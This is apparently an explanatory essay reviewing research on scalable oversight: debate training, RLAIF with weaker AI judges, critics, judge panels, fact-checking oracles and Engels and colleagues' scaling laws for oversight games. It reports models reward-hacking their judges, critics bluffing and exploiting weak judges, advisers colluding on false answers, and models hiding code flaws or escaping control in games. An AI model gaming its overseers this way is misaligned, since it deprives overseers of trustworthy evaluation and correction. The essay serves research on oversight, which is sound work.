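In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave early evidence that an opponent could help during training. They trained a debater to argue one side of a question about a story the judge couldn't see, and rewarded it for making the judge more confident in that side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. Training a consultant with no opponent made it more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate.

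After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story. The consultant's success with one judge was a much poorer guide to its success with another, so it seemed to have learned habits that suited that particular judge. However, the experiment tested an information gap rather than a capability gap, because the debaters had only 8 billion parameters and the judge was a version of the more capable GPT-4 Turbo.

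In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team studied a judge less capable than the model it assessed. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards, and reward hacking means earning high rewards without doing the task properly. The team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not update during training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

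Without a critic, the judge read each solution and voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. With a critic, the same model also wrote a critique of the solution, and the reward for the critique was the remaining share. If six of eight votes favoured the solution, the reward was 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. For comparison, the team trained another copy of the model with rewards from an answer key. In the other versions, they used the key only to measure results.

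They tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

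For example, suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the judge approves 63 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.53. After more training, the model still gives 70 right answers, but the judge now approves 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Approval has risen from 75% to 95%, and the judge's accuracy has fallen only from 81% to 71%, but its MCC has dropped to 0.15.

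| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of the answer key. This 2.1-point gain is based on only three training runs without a critic and four with one, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain it is.

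The critic's larger benefit was to make training more stable. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the model's accuracy declined after its peak even though its rewards kept rising. The model wrote more and more text aimed at influencing the verdict, while the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC held up much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't rely on stopping training there.

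The critic may not fully explain this result. To keep training with a critic stable, the team used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Slower learning alone could delay judge hacking. The skill gap was also modest. Even at its peak, the model trained with a critic had a solve rate only 8 percentage points above the judge's.

Skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on the answer key lost much more of its reward on unfamiliar problems than the model trained on the judge's verdicts. The researchers suggest that the judge makes similar errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the habits a model learns by fooling the judge on a few questions could work on many others.

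Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered the model's peak accuracy, and its performance then fell quickly.

### When the judge is weaker still

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning and replies. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than the unrestricted one. A critique slowed the resulting decline, and letting the model rebut the critique slowed it further. Accuracy was highest with both the critique and the rebuttal, lower with the critique alone, and lowest with neither.

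Training against the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced almost the same accuracy as training against the standard judge with only a critique. The rebuttal had not helped with the standard judge, so it seems to have partly made up for the weakened judge's lack of ability. The weakened judge's MCC was lower from the start, but with a rebuttal it fell no faster than the standard judge's with only a critique. The researchers suggest that how fast MCC falls may matter more than its level. This is plausible, because a judge that makes many random errors can still reward right answers more often than wrong ones.

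A judge's decline could depend on how far it lags behind the model or on how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training two small models on school maths problems, without a critic, in 12 pairings with eight judges. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which had half a billion parameters and solved 33% of test problems before training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially approved 80% of right answers.

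| Judge | Wrong answers approved at the start | Wrong answers approved in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |

Every judge in the table was larger than the model, yet by the end of training even the best one approved almost half of the wrong answers. A judge can therefore be more capable than the model and still be unreliable. Training with an answer key did not detectably improve this small model either, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve. But accuracy after that training was 32%, so the steep falls under the weakest judges do seem to come from those judges' rewards.

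Within each family, the model fooled the larger judge less. Across all 12 pairings, the better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, the less the model eventually fooled it, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation between the judge's lead over the model and how much the model fooled it was weaker, at −0.30, and could be chance. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner.

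These results suggest that the judge's own quality matters more than the size of the gap, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two effects statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it assessed, and it solved about as many problems as that model did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than the model.

### Critics that exploit the judge

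A critic gets more reward when the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one, so it can also benefit from the judge's errors. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the DeepMind team's critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that the model's accuracy then collapsed. When a judge rejects nearly every answer, correct answers get little more reward than wrong ones, so the model has almost nothing to learn from.

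The researchers blame the judge's preference for long critiques. Similarly, AI persuaders lost much of their advantage over people when they had to write short, slow replies. The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the solution has to withstand any attack.

The team therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the rewards of players that exceeded the limit. Private reasoning had no length limit. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

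These word limits may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error well enough for a weaker judge to understand. In one debate, the critic showed in fewer than 100 words that a solution relied on an impossible value, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. A flaw deep in a long proof could take many more words to explain, so the limits may hinder critics more as problems get harder.

The limits did not make the critics honest. In most runs, the team told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it for attacking them, and by the end it rarely conceded. Against the weakened judge, it relied mainly on bluffs. The team accepts some dishonesty because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the model's ability to write a first answer. In one test, the team told both sides to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors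 and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the model learned to ignore its instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that a model can improve while its judge gets worse. The model's accuracy on maths problems rose, but its critic increasingly exploited a weaker judge with unfounded criticism. The two results are compatible. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The judge still approves right answers at six times the rate of wrong ones, so training still favours right answers, but nobody could rely on the judge's rejections.

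The DeepMind team attributes the difference between the studies partly to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues used an easier set, and their model could already solve most of the problems and judge most answers correctly. The team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The DeepMind experiments used harder problems and more capable models, which left both the model and the critic more to learn. A critic also has fewer real errors to find when most answers are right, which could make bluffing more attractive.

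But the studies differed in several ways at once, so this explanation remains untested. The DeepMind critic also exploited its judge when its critiques had no length limit, so the limit may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems. Carro and colleagues consider preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

Rewarding the critic for honesty may not solve the problem either. In another experiment, the DeepMind team used the answer key to train a critic on solutions from a model that was no longer learning. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When the team instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge was too inconsistent to give the critic useful feedback or changed its verdicts too rarely.

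## Procedures that help a weaker judge

Word limits and rebuttals slowed the decline of a judge under training without making it more capable. Other changes might also help a judge whose skill stays the same. Researchers have tried letting the advisers concede, adding more judges, letting the judge look up a few facts, and training the judge on past debates. Nobody had trained the advisers in these experiments to win the judge's approval, so each procedure faced fairly mild pressure.

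### Letting advisers concede

The rules of debate require an adviser to keep arguing even if it realises halfway through that it is wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped this rule in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Their procedure borrows from human mediation, in which a mediator helps two parties find the point their dispute depends on, instead of ruling for one of them.

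Two strong models first answer a multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every conflict between the two arguments, and states which argument is stronger on each. Each model then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The models repeat this for up to five turns but stop as soon as they agree. The judge then reads their final positions and gives a verdict, which may reject an answer they agree on.

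In one question, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and pick which of five values appears along the way. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o first chose 6 and Claude chose 3/7. Each was then persuaded by the other, so they swapped answers, and on the next turn they swapped back. On the third turn, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again, while Claude stayed there, having found that 3 × 7 + 3 uses only three of the four numbers. The judge accepted their answer. But if GPT-4o had kept its answer on the first turn, the two would have agreed on 6 and the discussion would have ended in what Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", a shared wrong answer.

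The test used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two advisers started out with the right answer. It included two pairs of advisers and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger adviser | 64.6% |

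Debate did poorly in this comparison. One of the two advisers was right each time, so a judge could have scored 50% by picking one at random. Following the stronger adviser would have worked better than any of the procedures, but a judge may not know which adviser is stronger.

To remove that advantage, Jiang and colleagues also selected questions so that each adviser was right about half the time. Picking one of the advisers' first answers at random would then score about 50%. Averaged over all combinations of advisers, judges and question sets, disagreement resolution scored about 59% and debate about 42%, so disagreement resolution did favour correct answers. The exception was GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, where its accuracy was about 35%, worse than picking at random.

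The judge had very little to do with any of this. The advisers reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and the judge accepted all but two of the 607 answers they agreed on. Accuracy is therefore roughly

P(advisers agree on the right answer) + P(advisers still disagree) × q

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a remaining disagreement. With only 2% of cases left to the judge, raising q from 50% to 100% would add one percentage point.

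This helps explain why disagreement resolution, compared with debate, raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger tiers. Better judges could get more out of a debate, but their skill made little difference when the advisers had already agreed. The comparison used only one pair of advisers and no judge stronger than GPT-4.

Discussion may also use more computation than this benefit requires. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites earlier work in which debate between models improved their reasoning no more than a majority vote over the same number of answers. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their procedure with such a vote.

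### When the advisers are dishonest

Disagreement resolution hardly depends on the judge, so it depends almost entirely on the advisers. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if the advisers don't, but disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable. A debater gains by exposing its opponent's lie, whatever its own motives. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest adviser can refuse to concede and wait for the other to give way. If both advisers want the same false answer, they can agree on it, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would accept theirs.

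If one of the two advisers were honest, the judge would have some protection, because the liar would have to convince an equal instead of a weaker judge. In one test, the researchers made one adviser more persuasive. In another, they told it to make the other adviser feel validated and ready to agree. Accuracy changed by at most four points on 126 questions. But neither adviser was determined to defend a false answer, so the researchers did not test dishonesty.

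Even honest advisers gave little warning of their mistakes. The researchers counted high confidence as 0.75, medium as 0.5 and low as 0.25, then averaged the squared difference between that number and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An adviser that always reported high confidence would score about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The actual scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 for right answers and from 0.41 to 0.55 for wrong ones, so the advisers seem to have been nearly as confident when wrong as when right.

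These scores also weaken the theory behind the procedure. Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement resolution beats debate for a weak enough judge if the advisers' confidence is accurate. If β is the score just described, the proof guarantees that both advisers end up right at least 1 − 8β of the time. This is better than a coin toss only if β is below 1/16, or 0.0625. Not even the right answers scored that low, so the case for the procedure rests on the experiment.

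### Groups of human judges

Adding judges instead of changing the advisers is closer to how courts handle the same problem. Carro and colleagues, whose human judges improved after reading a debate, also sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The groups existed only in the analysis, so the members never met. The researchers decided each group's answer by simple majority and also by a vote weighted in proportion to each person's confidence, in which one person with a confidence of 90 outvoted two with 40 each.

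| Voting rule | Groups right before debate | Groups right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both rises are statistically significant, but voting itself probably contributed only part of them. If three people are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

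The people who had read a debate were right 58.6% of the time on average. For that average, the formula gives a majority vote an accuracy of 62.8%, almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Voting lowers accuracy when the average is below 50%. At 48.5%, the average before the debate, the formula gives the majority an accuracy of only 47.8%. Voting therefore helps only after something else has made the members right more often than wrong.

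The confidence weights may have added nothing. The weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the simple vote in 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the same people then discussed the question in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another arrangement, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. The people's accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is also within the range of chance, and their confidence rose again.

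### Panels of AI judges

The AI panels had three or seven members. Carro and colleagues again assigned some judges a true general belief and others a false one, and one group was always larger by one judge. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels drew their judges from five models made by three companies, and each judge also had an invented background, such as a religion and a political affiliation. The table shows accuracy before and after the judges discussed the debate.

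| Panel | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 3 copies that had to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 7 copies | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 mixed judges | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 mixed judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Forcing the copies to agree produced the worst result. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25% of the time when it didn't, while judges in the majority rarely changed theirs in either case. The judges who switched were mostly joining the larger side, which was no more likely to be right. But the 4.1% of panels that never reached agreement were counted as wrong, which could account for most of the five-point fall in accuracy.

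Voting without discussion did slightly better, at 53.8% for three copies and 56.3% for seven, though neither was a significant improvement on the panel's vote before the debate. Voting had little chance to help because, in half of the panels, most members had instructions to hold the false belief. If members voted as instructed, the majority would be right about half the time, however many judges took part.

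Discussion helped only the mixed panels, and only the gain for seven judges was statistically significant. In those panels, judges in the minority who held the false belief switched to the right answer 28% of the time, while those who held the true belief abandoned it 11% of the time. Among seven copies, the pattern reversed, with rates of 9% and 17%. The mixed panels differed from the copies in both their models and their invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity mattered. It also didn't test voting with mixed panels.

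Shared errors are a more general reason why extra AI judges add so little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many fully independent judges would supply as much evidence as a panel of n models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In a panel of nine models, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

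With the same ρ, three judges are worth 1.7 independent votes and seven are worth 2.1, so more than doubling the panel adds less than half a vote. No panel could be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. The correlation varies from task to task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 votes, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

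A diverse jury is therefore a weaker defence against systematic errors than you would expect from its size, at least if all its members are language models. Carro's mixed panels still improved when their members talked to each other. Perhaps a judge from another model family sometimes offers an argument the others hadn't considered, even if the judges share most of their mistakes.

### Keeping only confident verdicts

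An overseer can discard verdicts in which the judge has little confidence. Carro and colleagues calculated how accurate their human judges would have been with such a filter. Without it, 61.3% of judgments after the debate were right. Among judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were right. At 85 or above, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained.

That last group contains only about 60 judgments, so its true accuracy could be some ten points higher or lower. One in four of these confident judgments was still wrong. By these figures, about 56% of the discarded judgments were right, which is little better than guessing. Someone would need another way to settle those cases, which probably include many of the questions the overseer most needs help with.

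The filter works only if judges are right more often when they are more confident, and a persuader can influence confidence too. In consultancy, people became much more confident but no more accurate, so a filter would have let through more verdicts without improving their accuracy. Training a model only on confident approvals would reward it for making judges feel sure.

The same confidence filter could do harm with AI judges. If confidence carried no information, a randomly chosen right answer from a set of judges would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time. After the debate, this happened 83% to 89% of the time among members of the AI panels with a true belief, but only 10% to 37% of the time among those with a false belief. A filter would therefore have kept the second group's mistakes and discarded its corrections. In another test, Gemma 3 4B reported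 an average confidence of 94, but only 28% of its answers were right.

### Checking a few facts

A judge who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to look up parts of it, but in a 2026 experiment, the judge performed worse when given a limited chance to do this.

The experiment used 106 questions about three fictional continents. Claude Opus 4.6 invented the continents and a page of history and politics for each, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the page and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either another copy of that model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask an "oracle", a separate copy of the 70B model that had the page, whether the text supported a particular claim. The oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

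| Checks allowed | 70B judge sided with the liar | 8B judge sided with the liar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

Each row covers 318 debates, except the last, which covers 39. A judge with no checks would have made only about one error in 39 debates, so the last row doesn't show that twenty checks are better than none. The harm from one or two checks is much clearer for the larger judge.

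The experimenter read the debates that the judges decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main causes of the new errors. In about 60% of the larger judge's new errors, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle said no. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the party had paid but did not say whether anyone disputed it. The oracle should have replied "not addressed", but it said no, which discredited the honest debater's argument because of those two words.

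The smaller judge's new errors mostly came from poor choices of what to check. In about 80% of them, it asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant claim the liar had made, then took the oracle's confirmation as support for the liar's whole case. A debate contains dozens of claims, and one "yes" or "no" is very little evidence about most of them, but both judges gave the reply too much weight. A better oracle would reduce the errors that come from checking the wrong claims, but it wouldn't stop judges from giving its replies too much weight.

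Checking has worked better in other settings. In the dispute over 1,024 steps, the judge also makes only one check, but by then the debaters have narrowed their disagreement to the step that decides the case. In the laboratory games of Boudreau and McCubbins, a small chance that someone would check the advisers' statements helped weaker listeners, because the advisers knew about it beforehand. In this experiment, the experimenter reused the same finished debates for every number of checks, so the threat of a check could not deter the liar, and the honest debater could not explain a misleading "no". Letting each debater choose which of the opponent's claims to check might keep the judge from wasting its checks, though the experiment did not try this.

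The liars in these debates were also unusually easy to catch. A judge who knew nothing about the continents sided with the honest debater 98% of the time, which left the checks almost no room to improve the result. The same few checks could help more against a more skilled liar.

### Training the judge

A model may judge debates badly only because it has had no practice. In 2024, George tested this in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on subjects such as chemistry and law. To reduce each question's ten options to two, another model picked the most plausible wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4o then debated for three turns, one defending that answer and the other defending the right one. The judge could see all the text.

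George trained each judge on 500 of these debates along with the right answers. Training on any questions of the same kind might raise a model's score, so for comparison, a second copy of each judge trained on the same 500 questions without debates. Both copies then answered 1,000 new questions.

| Procedure | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debate by GPT-4o | 73.2% | 79.3% |
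| Debate by GPT-4o, best of four replies | 75.2% | 79.8% |

The gains of four to seven points depended on training. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge never beat the copy trained without debates, whichever model was debating. Training also failed when the debaters in the 500 debates ranged in skill from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. George suspects the judge then learned to ignore the arguments, which would make sense if many of them were poor.

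The skill gap mattered more for GPT-3.5, the weaker judge. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated before a trained GPT-3.5 judge, accuracy was 69.8%, hardly better than without a debate. GPT-4o mini reached 77.7% when judging debates between copies of itself, so most of its improvement did not require stronger debaters. GPT-4o mini's best score was only about equal to the 79.8% that GPT-4o achieved after training on the questions alone.

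A commenter objected that the trained judge might do best on GPT-4o's debates because it had trained on them, and worse on debates by weaker debaters because their style was unfamiliar. George replied that the debaters ranked in about the same order with an untrained judge, so the trained judge was probably responding to real differences in skill. This reply answers only part of the objection, because a judge can recognise the better debater without knowing who is right.

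Later experiments have made judge training look less essential. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the three judges that benefited from debate had no such training, though all were much newer than GPT-3.5. Training a judge might teach it to check a critic's claims but can't improve the critic.

Researchers also differ on whether the judge should keep learning. Arnesen and colleagues first trained a judge to give calibrated probabilities, so that answers it rates 70% likely are right about 70% of the time, and then used it to train their debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li trained the weaker model on material from debates between stronger models before using it to supervise a strong model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* instead kept the judge fixed.

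Retraining the judge on the model's latest arguments could correct some of the errors the model has learned to exploit, and George suggested training the judge and debaters together as a next step. But each round of retraining needs questions with known answers, so the judge practices on problems that somebody can already solve, and what it learns may not carry over to harder ones.

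## How the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap widens

A procedure that helps a judge supervise today's models may fail with the next generation, so developers need to know how quickly a judge's chance of success falls as models become more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues tried to plot this decline as a curve. About 15 language models played four games in which an overseer (the "Guard") tries to stop an opponent (the "Houdini") from deceiving it or escaping its control.

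### From general ability to skill at a game

Every model played both roles and got a separate Elo rating for each, because a model that hides its own lies well may be poor at spotting another model's.

These task ratings cover only models that have already played. To make predictions about other models, the researchers related each task rating to the model's general ability, for which they used its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected the relationship to have three stages. Below some minimum ability, a model plays so badly that small improvements make no difference, much as a toddler can't make legal chess moves. Above the minimum, skill rises with ability. Eventually the model plays as well as anyone can, and further ability adds nothing. If g is general ability, the task rating is

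E₁ when g is at most g₁

E₁ + m × (g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂

E₂ when g is at least g₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are the lowest and highest task ratings, and g₁ and g₂ are the levels of general ability at which the task rating starts and stops rising. The slope, m, is how many points the task rating rises for each extra point of general ability. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points in general ability gains 50 in the game.

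The researchers first tried this on a counting game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. All three stages appeared. The weakest models often broke the rules, the more capable models in the middle range played better than the less capable ones, and the strongest played perfectly, so more capability no longer helped.

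An overseer's chance of winning depends on both slopes, but in different ways. The table, calculated with the Elo formula, shows how often an overseer would win if it started by winning half its games against opponents of equal general ability, then stayed the same while its opponents became more capable.

| Opponent's slope | 200 points behind | 400 points behind | 800 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
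| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |

The overseer's slope makes no difference here because this overseer never improves. Human judges are in roughly the same position, so a steep overseer slope helps only if people can hand the job to a more capable AI model that they have reason to trust.

### What the slopes looked like

In the debate game, the overseer was the judge and won by choosing the right answer after three rounds. Judges with greater general ability did better, but debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat as their general ability increased, so more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to choose the wrong answer.

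The flat slope is good news about debate, but more capable models may still be better at lying. One of the two debaters always defends the right answer, so when the debaters become more capable, both the liar and its opponent argue better, and the two improvements may cancel out. The slope is weak evidence about what happens when a strong liar faces a weak honest debater, or when a single adviser has no opponent.

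The second game was Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify one hidden Mafia player. At night the Mafia player eliminates a villager, and by day everyone talks and votes to eliminate a suspect. The villagers act as the overseers and win by voting out the Mafia player, who wins by surviving until only one villager is left. Both sides improved roughly linearly with general ability, but the villagers improved faster, so ability helped detection more than deception in this game. Villagers whose ability stayed the same would still lose more often as the Mafia player improved.

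The other two games gave mixed results. When opponents hid flaws in computer programs, greater ability helped them much more than it helped overseers, although the opponents started well behind. More capable models produced more flaws that worked, but the working flaws were no harder to spot. In a simulated escape from a company's control, greater ability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents.

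Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for games in which the overseer has the advantage when both players are equally capable, and in which becoming more capable helps the overseer a lot but the opponent only a little.

### Oversight through a chain

If an overseer has no hope of winning a direct contest with a much stronger model, it might still oversee that model in stages. People start with a model they trust and use it to vet a slightly more capable one. If the new model passes, it vets the next, and so on up to the model they want to use. The researchers call this nested scalable oversight. Smaller gaps make each contest easier for the overseer, but it has to win every one, because a model that wrongly passes would vet the next.

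If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. When both slopes are 1, it is

[1 / (1 + 10^((R − A + A/n)/400))]^n

Here A is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final target, R is the target's lead over the first overseer in task ratings, and n is the number of equal steps.

Suppose A is 400 and R is 0. The final target is then much more capable in general than the first overseer, but only as good at defeating oversight as the first overseer is at overseeing, so each side wins a single contest half the time.

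Adding a model halfway between the first overseer and the final target, 200 points from each in general ability, raises the chance of success from 50% to 57.7%. With slopes of 1, the middle model rates 200 points lower than the final target as an opponent and 200 points higher than the first overseer as an overseer. The first overseer therefore has a 200-point advantage when vetting the middle model, which has the same advantage when vetting the final target. Each step succeeds 76% of the time, so the chance that both succeed is 57.7%.

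The table extends the example to longer chains. Its last column instead assumes that the overseer and opponent are equally skilled whenever their general ability is equal, so R is also 400.

| Steps | Overseer's advantage per step (R = 0) | Success per step | Success of the whole chain | Whole chain if the game is even (R = 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76.0% | 57.7% | 5.8% |
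| 3 | 267 points | 82.3% | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 300 points | 84.9% | 52.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 360 points | 88.8% | 30.6% | 0.03% |

The second step adds 200 points to the overseer's advantage, but the third adds only 67 and the fourth 33. The advantage never reaches 400 points, which is what the overseer would have against an opponent of equal ability, so each step succeeds less than 91% of the time. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Beyond two steps, this overall chance falls because the added opportunities to fail outweigh the benefit of easier contests.

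In the even game, a chain never helps. Smaller steps reduce the overseer's disadvantage without eliminating it, so the overseer still wins each contest less than half the time, and adding contests lowers the overall chance of success. With slopes of 1, a chain can help only if the overseer has an advantage at equal ability.

When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches A × ln(10)/400, where A is the gap in general ability. That is about one step for every 174 points, so a gap of 1,500 points would take about nine steps.

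Within any one game, a more capable target generally lowers the overseer's chances. But the paper also finds that if R stays fixed, a wider gap in general ability makes oversight easier. With R still 0 and A raised from 400 to 800, the best chain has five steps and succeeds 88% of the time instead of 58%. R can stay the same across a wider gap only if opponents get less out of their ability, so this result compares two different games.

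### Success at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied the fitted slopes to their four games, choosing the best number of steps for each. They estimate that at a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% against hidden flaws in programs and 9.4% in the simulated escape. These rates fall further as the gap grows.

Debate looks much better than the other games, but its estimated success rate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the team's first summary, success in all four games falls quickly to zero after a gap of about 1,000 points. In the published paper, debate instead levels off near 50%, which makes more sense for a choice between two answers.

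Debate's low figure may mostly reflect how poor the weak judges were, rather than the gap. That would be the case if more capable debaters are no better at misleading a judge, because a weak judge should then do about as well against strong debaters as against weak ones. Wang's training experiments also suggested that judge quality matters more than the gap, since a judge's own quality predicted its failures better than its lead over the model did.

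The Mafia estimate has a similar problem. If each day's vote eliminated a random player, the villagers would catch the Mafia player 38% of the time when the game starts by day and 47% when it starts at night, although Engels and colleagues say that random players would almost never win the three games other than debate. Both figures are well above the estimated 13.5%, so the villagers would do better by choosing whom to eliminate at random. Either a much more capable Mafia player would somehow stop them from doing so, or the straight lines give a figure that is too low.

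Even the best of these estimates is far below what other industries accept. The researchers mention that American regulators require nuclear reactors to keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. They also point out that developers would have to repeat the process with each new generation of models. If each round fails with probability p and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

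ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

rounds. With a 10% chance of failure, that takes between six and seven rounds, and with 1% it takes 69. At debate's estimated failure rate of 48.3%, it takes one.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

The tested models covered a range of only 274 points, from Llama 3.2 3B at 1103 to a version of GPT-4o at 1377, so even the headline figures, which are for a 400-point gap, assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data. The calculation also leaves out the final flat stage of the skill curve. If opponents reached their limit first, as they might in a game with a perfect strategy, wider gaps would reduce the chance of successful oversight less than estimated. If overseers reached theirs first, wider gaps would reduce it more, and adding stronger overseers to the chain would no longer help.

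Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what voters like, which the researchers say is why a few models didn't fit the curve in the counting game. Elo ratings can also shift when the set of competitors changes. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged game-playing programs varied significantly depending on which other programs took part. A 400-point gap may therefore not represent the same difference in skill from one year to another.

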